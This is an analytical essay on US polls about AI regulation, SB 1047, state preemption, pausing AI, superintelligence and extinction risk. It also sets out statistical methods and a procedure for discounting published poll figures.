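Above all, people in the joint poll still read a description of the bill before giving their opinion of it. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts, cites the poll after naming "The Average Californian" as the bill's most important supporter. A safer reading is that most Californian voters liked the bill after reading a short summary with arguments from both sides.

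### Polls on barring states from regulating AI

Two of the California polls also asked which level of government should regulate AI, and their results also seemed to conflict. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said policies for safe AI were best handled at the federal level and 25% said at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% said California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% said only the federal government should regulate AI. Many people apparently prefer federal rules but would rather have state rules than none.

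That distinction matters in the fight over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, some Republicans in Congress considered adding a similar measure to the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* and the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, report polls from that month that seem to give opposite accounts of what voters wanted.

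| | Institute for Family Studies, with YouGov | TechNet, with Morning Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Support or oppose Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | "Which of the following would you prefer, even if neither is exactly right?" |
| Answers offered | Support, oppose or unsure | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence" |
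| Result | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure | 71% national policy, 29% state policies |

The institute's question described what states would lose and didn't mention any federal rules to replace their laws. The reference to military spending may also have put off people who dislike unrelated additions to a defense bill. TechNet described the benefit, a single policy, without saying that Congress would have to block state laws to get it. Its respondents also couldn't choose both federal and state rules, or answer "don't know". A person who wants Congress to pass a national AI law, but wants states free to act until it does, could truthfully side with the majority in both polls.

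TechNet had already asked people how concerned they were that China might be winning the AI race. After the 71% result, it gave them about a dozen more questions and statements, most of which presented state laws as a problem, and then asked them to choose again. Support for a national policy rose to 75%, the figure TechNet put at the top of its findings. The extra arguments raised support by only four points, so the answers on offer probably mattered more.

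Both organizations also overstated their results. The Institute for Family Studies claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, but 43% of Trump voters opposed it, with 25% in favor and 32% unsure. TechNet wrote in its summary that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the wording in the question was "national security standards", which far fewer people would expect a city or state to set.

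The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence because it used a random-sample panel. It found that 52% of adults thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% thought the states should, and 33% were not sure. Without the unsure group, 78% favored the federal government, so TechNet's 71% is believable as a measure of who people want in charge. But people who want the federal government to lead may also want states to regulate AI. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI and 59% opposed the ten-year ban. Common Sense Media campaigned against the ban, but its two results are consistent with each other and with Annenberg's.

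Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that preemption was still contested in late November. In *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project announced that wide majorities in the two sponsors' districts opposed efforts to "water down chatbot safety laws". That phrase is an opponent's description of the draft, and a voter could object to watering down safety laws but still accept a three-year pause on state rules if Congress passed strong ones of its own.

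## Polls on human extinction, superintelligence and pausing AI

Support for California's SB 1047 varied by 49 points, largely because of how pollsters described the bill. Support for slowing AI down in general is much steadier.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. YouGov asked about a pause in three different wordings and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against. That April Rethink Priorities, a research organization, put a similar question to 2,444 adults from the opt-in platform Prolific. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, whereas YouGov, in one of its versions, told respondents that more than 1,000 had signed. Rethink Priorities estimated that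 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower support. But 60% supported the pause in a YouGov version that also mentioned opposition to it, so the sample or the answer options may matter as much. In all four versions, at least twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

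Questions about the pace of AI give equally lopsided results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% said too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% about right, while 16% weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults, also from a random panel, by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC. In that poll, 64% said too quickly, 8% too slowly and 27% about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

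AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone gave an opinion. If views hadn't changed since February, most of Pew's unsure respondents would have called the pace right or too slow when pressed, and few would have called it too fast. Opt-in and voter polls also found majorities who think AI is moving too fast. Fox News found in January that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and YouGov (2026) reports 71% from a May poll.

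Most Americans also consistently want more regulation. In June and July 2026, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development.

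Surveys disagree on whether AI does more good or harm. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had found that 9% expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Monmouth described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", which may have made people think of frightening machines, and Rethink Priorities offered answers that leaned only slightly toward good or harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports figures close to Monmouth's, with 9% saying more good, 39% more harm and 52% equal amounts.

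### Superintelligence and the choice of alternatives

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, means AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute released the poll alongside a statement it had organized calling for a prohibition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow it once developers had shown they could make it safe and control it.

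Those two groups want different laws, and a cruder question would not separate them. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an earlier YouGov poll for AIPI, which asked about regulation to prevent superintelligence. Perhaps half of that 63% would have accepted proof of safety instead if the poll had offered that option.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette's full report on the Future of Life Institute survey, shows what respondents read before answering. They read that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. This is a fair summary, but it must have been the first that many respondents had seen.

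The Future of Life Institute also says that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That is the share who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". About another 11% chose normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Bryson Gillette adds the two groups and puts the share who would let development go ahead under current conditions at 16%.

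Respondents could also support several policies at once. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. The poll doesn't show which policy those respondents would choose if they could have only one.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) does. In June 2026 AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe:

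| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was doing nothing, but 21% when the alternative was safety standards. Most people apparently prefer safety standards to a ban, and a ban to doing nothing. A campaigner could accurately quote the 63% and an AI company the 21%.

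AIPI used opt-in panels, and one of its results looks suspicious. It found less concern about AI among voters aged 18 to 34 (41%) than among those 65 and older (73%), whereas Pew's and Annenberg's random panels show more negative views among the young. Bogus respondents claiming to be young may have contributed to AIPI's result. Bogus responses are much less likely to explain the 42-point drop in support for the ban, since both questions came from the same survey.

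### Estimates of the chance of extinction

Figures on extinction vary much more than figures on pace. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine. The table sets its result beside those from 2023:

| Survey | Question (shortened) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | AI very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, no time limit | 44% |
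| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| The same | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| The same | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
| The Argument, 2026 (Jain) | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

YouGov's question covered the distant future, which explains part of the gap. The answer scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", so people could acknowledge a small risk without being counted in the 9% or 22%. The most common answer in its poll was "not at all likely". When it asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, and AI came last among the five specific threats listed. The Argument asked a different question from both, so its 27% is not evidence that belief in the danger has risen or fallen since 2023.

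Asking for a percentage instead of a word creates other problems. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed that people often say "50%" when they mean "I have no idea". This matters much more for a rare event than for a coin toss. If 60 people in 100 put the chance of extinction at 1%, 25 put it at 10%, and 15 who have no idea say 50%, the median (the middle answer) is 1%, but the average is 10.6%, and about 70% of that average comes from the 15 people with no idea.

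Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought human extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. It estimated that the average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who actually said so.

People also pay too little attention to time spans. A steady 10% risk per decade amounts to 41% over 50 years (1 − 0.9⁵), and few people would work that out during a survey. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes an experiment in which ordinary forecasters put the chance that Syria's government would fall within three months at 40%. Others, asked about six months, said 41%. Rethink Priorities' respondents did distinguish between 10 and 50 years, but the organisation seems to have asked the same people about both, which would have drawn their attention to the difference.

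The format of the answer can matter even more. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". Neither number is a good measure of what people believe, because most people have probably never had a number in mind.

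### Opinions made up on the spot

Rethink Priorities itself warned that answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions". The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this worry in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in consecutive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance. He concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, given more or less at random.

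Some survey respondents give opinions even on laws that don't exist. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed in and around Cincinnati gave an opinion on repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion. The share rose to about half when interviewers said that President Clinton wanted the repeal, or that Republicans in Congress did.

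Made-up answers can understate the ratio of supporters to opponents of a pause as well as exaggerate it. If 30% of Rethink Priorities' respondents had no opinion and split evenly between support and opposition, genuine supporters outnumbered genuine opponents by 36% to 10%, a higher ratio than the published 51% to 25%. But if all of them backed a pause because the question mentioned that technology leaders had signed a letter, genuine opinion was 21% for and 25% against. Pew's question on the pace of AI is less prone to this problem, because it contains no such hint and lets people say they aren't sure.

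The best evidence on whether Americans have real opinions about AI comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers on whether AI would affect the country positively or negatively was 0.64. In the simplest version of Converse's theory, some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random, so the correlation equals the share of people with fixed opinions, which here would be 64%.

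That leaves 36% answering at random, which is probably an overestimate. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that much of the instability Converse found came from vague questions, which people with settled views can interpret differently each time. Annenberg's respondents were hardly more consistent (0.66) on the factual question of how often they used AI, though their use may have changed between interviews. On the other hand, the 0.64 figure excludes about 150 people, most of whom presumably said they weren't sure in at least one interview. Most Americans probably have a general attitude to AI, even if few have thought about a pause.

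### How much the issue matters to people

People can hold a real opinion about AI even if the issue has low salience for them, meaning that it matters little to them compared with other issues. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot.

Measures of how much the public cares about AI depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions it first. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But people call many issues urgent when asked about them one at a time. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, people name the country's biggest problems in answer to an open question. In September 2026, only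 1% mentioned the advancement of computers or technology, compared with 30% who mentioned the government or poor leadership.

Blue Rose Research gave people a list of issues, so its ranking falls between these extremes. AI came 29th of 39. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* quotes Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, who cites this ranking to argue that a populist backlash hasn't arrived. He points out that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without much political result. He expects a real backlash when unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI.

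Thinking that AI is likely to cause human extinction barely seems to affect how highly people rank it as an issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, so only about 2% did both. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely and about 5% of everyone else. If a quarter of voters firmly expected AI to kill everyone, more of them would probably list it as a priority. Some may feel that nothing can be done, but many probably don't take their own answer very seriously.

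Advocates have had trouble turning fear of extinction into political action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers want to mobilize the public, so they had good reason to look for what works, but a message test measures people's immediate reactions, not what they do later.

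Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also measured whether people signed petitions on Change.org. They presented competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions, but they made people less likely to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The experiment concerned jobs and the economy, so fear of extinction might work differently, but it shows that changing someone's opinion in a survey doesn't necessarily make them more politically active.

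### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterms of November 3, 2026 tested whether opinions about AI affected votes. Beforehand, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. But Ortutay and Sanders described data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI, as prominent in major races.

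Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and analysts drew different lessons about AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. The groups' results are hard to interpret because they chose which races to enter and Democrats were winning widely anyway.

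Both accounts fit the polls. Most voters disliked the pace of AI, but those who wanted to slow it down had no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. An issue can't easily swing a national election when voters see so little difference between the parties on it.

Polls in which few people name AI as their main issue may understate its influence on votes. Someone who votes against a candidate because a data center has raised their electricity bill may tell a pollster that their main issue is the cost of living. Local opposition to data centers was also growing before the election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of people who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and the share strongly opposed from 31%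 to 44%. Opposition rose by about as much among people surveyed both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the rise.

### Whether the majorities amount to a mandate

The Future of Life Institute calls its results "a clear mandate" for caution. The evidence for this is strongest where majorities still favor caution after hearing about its drawbacks. In Gallup's poll, 80% chose safety rules even if that meant slower development. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. AIPI found at least 59% in favor of oversight in each of eight questions.

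Skeptics reply that opinion this shallow will shift when people feel the drawbacks of a pause or hear opponents' arguments. Slower development and losing a lead to China would harm the country, but people react more strongly to harms that affect them personally. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Higher bills turned people against AI, but a pause would have drawbacks too. When Bryson Gillette asked about reasons to develop expert-level AI, 83% called curing diseases a good one, so an advertisement claiming that a pause would delay a cancer treatment might turn many people against a pause.

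Opinion can also shift without a campaign. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Opinion could move just as far in the other direction if AI produces benefits that people notice.

The skeptics' argument is much stronger against a pause than against regulation. In the California poll that a critic of SB 1047 helped to write, hearing more of the opponents' case cut supporters' lead from 37 points to 15 but didn't reverse it. In AIPI's survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell sharply without any campaign against it, once respondents could choose safety standards instead. A legislator who votes for mandatory safety testing is therefore probably siding with most voters, but one who votes for a pause could lose voters to any opponent who proposes testing instead.

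## How much to discount a published figure

A legislator deciding how to vote on AI safety standards needs to know how far a poll could be wrong, and in which direction. Some published figures on AI are several times too high, while others are roughly right but answer a different question from the one people use them for. No fixed discount suits both, but an aide or researcher can follow the same procedure each time:

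1. Find the exact question and answer options, where the sample came from and who paid for the survey.
2. Decide whether the decision depends on a level, a ranking, a difference between groups or a trend.
3. Identify the error most likely to be large, and work out whether it makes the figure too high or too low.
4. Look for a survey that asked about the same thing in different words, preferably with a different kind of sample.
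5. Write down a range instead of a single number.

Reading the survey question is often enough to decide how much to discount a figure. If the sponsor won't supply the wording, the figure isn't usable as evidence. If the wording gives only one side's case, the result shows how people react to that case. A sponsor's interest in the result is a good reason to read the full questionnaire, but not enough reason to reject the poll.

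Knowing how accurate a figure the decision requires can save a lot of work. A legislator who wants to know whether most voters think AI is moving too fast doesn't need to know whether the true share is 58% or 68%, since both are majorities. But a legislator funding a counseling service for teenagers attached to chatbots needs to know roughly how many there are, because a figure three times too high could lead to a service three times too large.

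The most likely error depends on the subject. Opt-in samples tend to overstate rare behavior, because bogus respondents tend to say yes. For a bill that few people have heard of, the question's description of it usually matters most. When a survey asks people what they would do, their answers may differ from what they would actually do, which is called hypothetical bias. A random sample is a good sign, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pew Research Center notes that some probability-based polls in recent elections were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

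### Adding bias to chance

Statisticians combine bias and chance in a measure called root mean squared error, or total error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose an opt-in poll of 1,000 people has a bias of 6 points, about the average in Pew's tests, and half the respondents say yes. The standard error is 1.6 points, so the total error is √(6² + 1.6²), or 6.2 points. Interviewing 4,000 people would halve the standard error but reduce the total error only to 6.1 points, and interviewing 100,000 would reduce it to 6.0. Halving the bias while still interviewing 1,000 people would reduce the total error to 3.4 points.

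If an aide doesn't know the direction of the bias, a reasonable range is twice the total error either way. For this poll that is about 12 points, four times the margin of error a news report would give. If 63% of people in an opt-in poll say AI is moving too fast, that is therefore fairly good evidence of a majority, but 55% would not be. For a random panel with a bias of 3 points, the range is about 7 points either way. If the aide knows the direction of the bias, they should shift the figure to offset it as well as widen the range.

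Nobody knows the bias of a question about AI. Pew calculated its average errors from questions about facts such as smoking and employment, so they mostly reflect errors in who answers. A loaded question can add a much larger error.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a margin of error that includes bias. They put the response rate for a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 at about 1.4%. If nothing is known about the views of the other 98.6%, the total margin is about 49 points, compared with the published 2.8.

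Few people would believe that worst case, and a milder assumption gives a more useful answer. The bias from nonresponse is the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the gap between their views and those of respondents. If 97% don't respond and a gap of 5 points remains after weighting, the bias is 4.9 points.

### How far real polls miss

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014. The total error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the published margins implied. The 95% margin of error included the result for only 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of polls for the Senate.

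Election polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, and averaging polls doesn't remove an error they share. If each poll has a standard error of 2 points and all share a bias of 2 points, the total error is 2.8 points for one poll and 2.1 for an average of ten, and adding more polls can't bring it below 2.

Doubling the published margin to get the real one is a convenient summary of this study's results, not a general rule, as one of the study's authors said in reply to a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study. The commenter had pointed out that bias doesn't shrink as a sample grows. For the opt-in poll of 100,000 people, doubling the published margin would give 0.6 points, a tenth of the actual error.

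Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, found that 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign missed the gap between the two parties by 3.3 points on average, down from 5.3 in 2020. The error on either party's share is half as large. Most of the error in the gap was still in one direction. The polls overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points, and 2024 was the third presidential election in a row in which they overstated it.

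These results probably make polls on AI look more accurate than they are. Many pollsters in 2024 took account of how people had voted in 2020, which strongly predicts their next vote, but they have no similar official count of past attitudes to AI. Pasek and colleagues also found that pollsters who agreed on the overall result often disagreed widely about particular groups, especially Hispanic voters. A poll that is accurate for the whole country can therefore be wrong about a group within it, such as young people.

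### When 250,000 answers are worth fewer than ten

In 2021, official vaccination records gave researchers a rare chance to check surveys on something other than elections. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared two very large surveys with those records. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and the other, by the Census Bureau, had about 75,000 respondents per round. By May, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey overstated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people from a random panel was off by 4.

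The Facebook survey had too many graduates and didn't weight by education. That can't fully explain its error, because the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race and still missed by 14 points.

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard and one of Bradley's co-authors, had earlier devised a formula that shows how so large a survey can miss so badly:

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The important term is r, the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If people are selected at random and everyone selected responds, r is very close to zero.

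*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) calculates these terms for the Facebook survey from February to May 2021. The median values give 0.0079 × 33 × 0.49 = 0.128, an error of about 13 percentage points. The correlation of 0.0079 is tiny, but the survey reached only about one adult in a thousand each week, so the middle term multiplied it by 33.

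Meng's effective sample size expresses the same problem as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same total error. For a yes-or-no question, it is roughly p(1−p) divided by the total error squared. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021. For the opt-in poll of 1,000 people with 6 points of bias, it is 0.25/0.062², or about 65. Even an unlimited number of interviews would raise it only to 69. A random sample of 65 people can still tell a big majority from a small minority.

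Smaller academic surveys can also be inaccurate. Von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared 34 German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. In 29 surveys the error was too large for chance to explain, and 24 of these overstated vaccination. The records may also contain errors, but if they are roughly right, averaging the surveys would still have given too high a figure.

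### Combining a surprising figure with earlier evidence

When a new figure is far from earlier ones, an aide can combine them instead of choosing between them. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains a standard way to combine a new estimate with what one already had reason to believe. Each is weighted by one divided by its error squared, so the less reliable one counts for less.

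Take the claim that 28% of Americans have had a romance with an AI. The other surveys suggest 5% to 10%, so a fair starting point is 7.5% with an error of 2.5 points. The 28% came from an opt-in panel, concerned something rare and used a broad definition, so an error of 10 points is reasonable. The weights are 1/2.5² = 0.16 for the earlier evidence and 1/10² = 0.01 for the new figure. The combined estimate is

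(0.16 × 7.5 + 0.01 × 28)/(0.16 + 0.01) = 8.7%

The surprising figure raises the estimate by about one point. Someone who trusted the published margin of error would use a standard error of only 1.4 points for the 28% and arrive at 23%. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether the calculation includes bias.

The result also depends on how confident one was beforehand. Doubling the error on the earlier evidence to 5 points would raise the combined estimate to 11.6%. GiveWell acknowledges that the starting point is hard to justify formally. Its example is a beer-rating website that treats every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, and gives no formal reason for choosing ten. An aide should try two or three starting points and report the range of results.

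This calculation treats the two sources as independent. If five opt-in surveys share a bias, combining them as if they were independent makes the answer look more certain without making it more accurate. *Integrating representative and non-representative survey data for efficient inference* (2024) presents a model that combines biased and unbiased surveys and needs at least one unbiased survey to "anchor" the estimates. No survey on AI is known to be unbiased, but one from a random panel is usually the best substitute.

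### Changes over time and changes in the question

The designers of the Facebook survey replied to Bradley and colleagues in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can describe a survey's suitability for every purpose, such as tracking trends. Yang and colleagues later found evidence for this. They estimated that the survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the level of vaccination, about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next, and about 2,000 for the difference between women and men.

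Those figures make the survey look better than it was. The median error in the weekly change was only 0.7 points, but vaccination was rising by about 3.6 points a week, so the typical error was about a fifth of the change. The survey was still a fair guide to the past week's change, but it was a poor guide to the change since winter because small errors in one direction add up. An error of 0.7 points a week comes to 9 points over thirteen weeks, and Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's overestimate grew from a few points in January to 17 in May.

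In March 2021, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would be a perfect match). By May, the correlation had risen to 0.78.

Dreksler and colleagues list a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI. Even good pollsters sometimes have to change a question, which can break a trend. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, compared with 33% in August 2024, but Pew had changed the question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and only of people who had heard of them, while in 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one.

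Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording probably lowered the figure. Asking everyone may have raised it slightly, if some people who said they had never heard of chatbots had used one. So the real rise was probably at least 16 points, but the two surveys can't show its exact size. Pew's figures for ChatGPT, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in 2026, have the same problem.

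Pew explains both changes in footnotes, but someone copying the chart into a briefing would probably leave them out. An aide who needs a firmer comparison can look for a question that didn't change. For example, the question about how much adults had heard about chatbots kept the same wording, and the share who had heard a lot rose from 28% to 44% over the same period, which supports the view that use really grew.

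### The main figures after discounting

The table applies the procedure to the main figures from earlier sections. The ranges are judgments based on the evidence given there, not calculated margins of error.

| Published figure | Dominant error | Direction | Usable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Nonresponse | Unknown, probably small | Concern is far more common than excitement, and has barely changed since 2023 |
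| 28% of Americans have had an AI romance (Vantage Point) | Bogus respondents and a broad definition | Much too high | 5% to 10% have ever had a romantic exchange with a chatbot or felt attached to one |
| 72% of teenagers have used AI companions (Common Sense Media) | Broad definition | Too high as a measure of companionship | About a third have used one socially, and 12% to 21% for friendship or emotional support |
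| 40% of adults would date an AI (Top10) | Unweighted opt-in sample, with "maybe" counted as yes | Too high | In larger surveys, 3% to 6% think they could; nobody knows how many will |
| 80% of Gen Z would marry an AI (Joi AI) | Undisclosed method | Probably much too high | None |
| 42% of Americans see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products (Ipsos) | Yea-saying | Too high, perhaps by 10 points | People judge AI products less harshly than AI's effect on society |
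| 76% of Indians and 41% of Americans are willing to trust AI (Melbourne and KPMG) | Too many graduates in the Indian sample | Gap probably too wide | Indians are very probably less worried than Americans, but the size of the gap in trust is unknown |
| 77% of California voters supported SB 1047 (Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm) | Description with only the case for the bill | Too high | About 60% supported it after reading both sides |
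| 28% of California voters supported SB 1047 (California Chamber of Commerce) | Misleading description | Too low | The same |
| 63% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly (Pew) | Weakly held opinions | Unknown | A clear majority think so, but few treat it as a top issue |
| 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is proven safe, or ever (Future of Life Institute) | Choice of answers | Too high as support for a permanent ban | 30% chose "never", and many others would accept proof of safety |
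| 44% of Americans think AI is likely to cause extinction (YouGov) | Answer scale and non-attitudes | Too high as a measure of firm belief | Some people worry about extinction, but no reliable level exists |

These figures are more often too high than too low, partly because people repeat surprising numbers. Suppose the true share is 20% and ten polls each have a total error of 6 points, independent of one another. On average, the highest of the ten will show about 29%, and that poll is the most likely to make headlines. A figure that is famous for being surprising therefore deserves a larger discount than an ordinary result from the same kind of poll.

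### Unwelcome results

Every poll has flaws, so someone could use this procedure to dismiss any result they dislike. In *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, Madson and Hillygus (2019) found that people rated a poll as more credible when the majority agreed with them. They showed 600 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a poll, supposedly by Gallup, about making immigrants from Muslim countries register with the government. The description of the poll's methods was always the same, but randomly assigned groups saw 61% in favor, 61% against or an almost even split.

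Mechanical Turk is a poor source for estimating what share of the public holds a view, but this conclusion depends on differences between randomly assigned groups. People who clicked without reading would mostly have made those differences smaller. In a second experiment with a similar result, Hillary Clinton's supporters found a poll more credible when it showed her well ahead.

The best way to avoid choosing a discount to suit the answer is to set the rules before seeing the result. An aide can ask a colleague to remove the percentages from a survey report, then read the question and methods and write down the likely error, its direction and the result that would change the advice. Using the same starting values for every poll, such as 6 points of bias for an opt-in panel and 3 for a random one, also leaves less room for adjustment. Any exception should have a written reason that would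 apply equally to a poll with the opposite result.

If the figure is already in the headline, the aide can ask whether the discount would be the same if the poll's result were reversed. Anyone who rejects the Chamber's 28% because its question gave only one side's case should also reject the other side's 77%.

Some evidence suggests that objective standards help. *When Polls Disagree* describes an experiment before the 2016 presidential election in which people found polls more credible when their own candidate was ahead. This bias was smaller when the polls differed in objective signs of quality. The experiment didn't test rules written in advance. Such rules might work better, or people might just argue about who writes them.

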